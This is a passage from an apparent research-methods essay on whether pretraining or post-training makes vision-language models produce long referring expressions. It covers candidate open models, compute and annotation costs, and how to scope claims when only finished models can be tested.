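If pretraining is the main source of long expressions, the two backbones should differ clearly before instruction tuning and still differ in all four tuning conditions. The backbone could also determine how a model responds to tuning. If dense data added 8 words to A's expressions and 1 to B's, pretraining would matter a great deal even if the backbones had looked alike before tuning.

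If post-training is the main source, the results should look like the invented ones. The instruction data and the judge's labels would change the length by similar amounts with both backbones, and random labels would not change it.

A small backbone effect alone wouldn't refute the pretraining view, though. If nearly all web text describes things in the same leisurely way, A and B would learn the same habit and hardly differ. The two corpora should therefore differ in a way that could plausibly affect length. For example, one might contain a lot of scene description and the other a lot of dialogue in which people identify things in a few words. If the backbones still wrote alike after tuning, it would be hard to argue that the length comes from pretraining.

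One result would favour neither side. If the models' expressions were equally long whether a picture contained one dog or three, none of the training would have taught them to consider what the listener needs, and the differences between cells would only show what sets the default length.

### Models a researcher could use

In late 2026, the best starting point is probably *Apertus 1.5*, because its datasets and the checkpoints from its training stages are public. The release includes a multimodal base model, a pool of rated answers and the preference pairs the developers made from that pool. A researcher could tune the base model on short or dense descriptions, and could use the same method to build preference pairs with different labels.

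This covers two of the three factors. There is only one Apertus base model of each size, so the researcher can't vary the backbone. The 8-billion-parameter base model has already had about 4 trillion tokens of further pretraining on text, images and audio, so it is unsuitable for an experiment on image-text pretraining.

Molmo2 is better suited to that experiment. Clark and colleagues released its data and code, and checkpoints are available from the end of each of its three training stages. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also offers a version built on its own open language model, so researchers can inspect the backbone too. With these materials, someone could repeat the 32,000-step captioning stage using shorter captions.

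But Molmo2's earliest multimodal checkpoint isn't a base model in the sense used here. The stage its developers call pre-training uses 60% captioning, 30% pointing at objects and 10% text-only instruction data. The smallest Molmo2 also starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, according to Ai2's model card, so its language backbone had already been post-trained before it was trained on images. Molmo2's three training stages also include no helpfulness training.

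Other releases supply useful parts:

- *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) reuses the 85 million image-text pairs and roughly 22 million instruction examples of its predecessor without changing them, so a researcher could draw on the same data.
- *MOSS-VL Technical Report* lists base and instruction-tuned checkpoints from two independent training runs of the same architecture. These could give a rough idea of how much two multimodal base models differ, although the runs may share a language model.
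- Google DeepMind has released Gemma 4, which accepts images, in base and tuned versions and five sizes. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains that this size has no separate vision encoder, which removes one possible source of its habits. But this is an open-weights release, so it's better for comparing versions than for tracing a habit to training data.

The backbone is the hardest factor to arrange. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* and the Olmo project both provide base language models with documented data, but their architectures differ, so comparing them would have the same problem as comparing OLMo and T5.

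### What it would cost

The alternative is to pretrain two backbones, which takes a lot of computing time but is realistic at a small scale. *LoopVL* pretrained its own language model on 75 billion tokens. At the rate of Han and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, that many tokens would take about 7,400 processor-hours for one backbone, or roughly 610 processor-days for two.

Li and colleagues used 25,000 GPU-days for the visual training of 34 backbones, or about 735 per backbone, with about 17 million examples each. Scaling that down to LLaVA-1.5's 1.2 million examples gives about 53 GPU-days per run. This estimate is probably too high for a 7-billion-parameter model because Li and colleagues also trained models ten times that size.

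The researcher can save half of this by instruction-tuning 12 models and running DPO on copies of them. Each DPO model can then be compared with the model it started from, which makes the effect of DPO easier to measure. But the comparisons of backbones and instruction data would rely on only 12 independent runs, so their margins would be wider than the ones calculated above.

DPO itself requires few resources. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), 89 preference pairs and 4.5 minutes of GPU time were enough to change the style of a very small text-only model. In blind comparisons, the model's answers after training beat its earlier ones 18 times, lost twice and tied four times. Liang and colleagues trained their larger multimodal models on four GPUs, updating only a small set of added weights.

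Paying the listeners would also be affordable, at about $1,600. If three people heard 200 expressions from each of the 24 models, they would make 14,400 choices. At 20 seconds per choice, that is 80 hours of work, and Wright and Suhr paid an average of $19.67 an hour.

The main experiment would need about 1,250 GPU-days, a twentieth of what Li and colleagues used. This is too much for most linguistics departments but manageable for a well-funded laboratory. The main weakness would be the backbones, because models trained on 75 billion tokens would have learned far less than commercial ones, and tuning might affect them differently. Someone with a smaller budget could start with the Apertus base model and test only instruction data and DPO.

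### What to do with only finished models

Researchers who can't train models can still learn more about where linguistic behaviour comes from by choosing model families that were trained differently and checking whether one developer used another's model to write its tuning data. Four sizes of one model are closer to one observation than to four, because they usually share their training data. If a family has a public base version or checkpoints from different training stages, researchers can test those without training anything.

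Varying the prompt also helps. A study of long descriptions could use a neutral request, one that asks for brevity and one that explains what the listener can see, each in several wordings. If the extra length disappears under some of these prompts, the finding is about the model's default behaviour and not its ability.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a model may be able to do something that no prompt in the study brings out. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* compared prompting with training as ways to control how models describe images. A 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 24.5 percentage points higher after instruction tuning and DPO than with prompting alone on one set of instructions, and 21.9 points higher on another.

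The claims should then match the evidence. "These five models write longer referring expressions than people do when given these prompts" is a claim that finished models can support. "Models don't learn brevity from text" isn't. A limitations section could put it like this:

> We tested only instruction-tuned models, so we cannot tell whether their long descriptions come from text pretraining, image-text pretraining, instruction tuning or helpfulness training.

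If the researchers also tested one base version and found that it gave shorter descriptions, they could add that post-training probably contributed to the length in that model family. Both versions would need to have had the same prompt, and the difference would need to hold up with other sets of examples.
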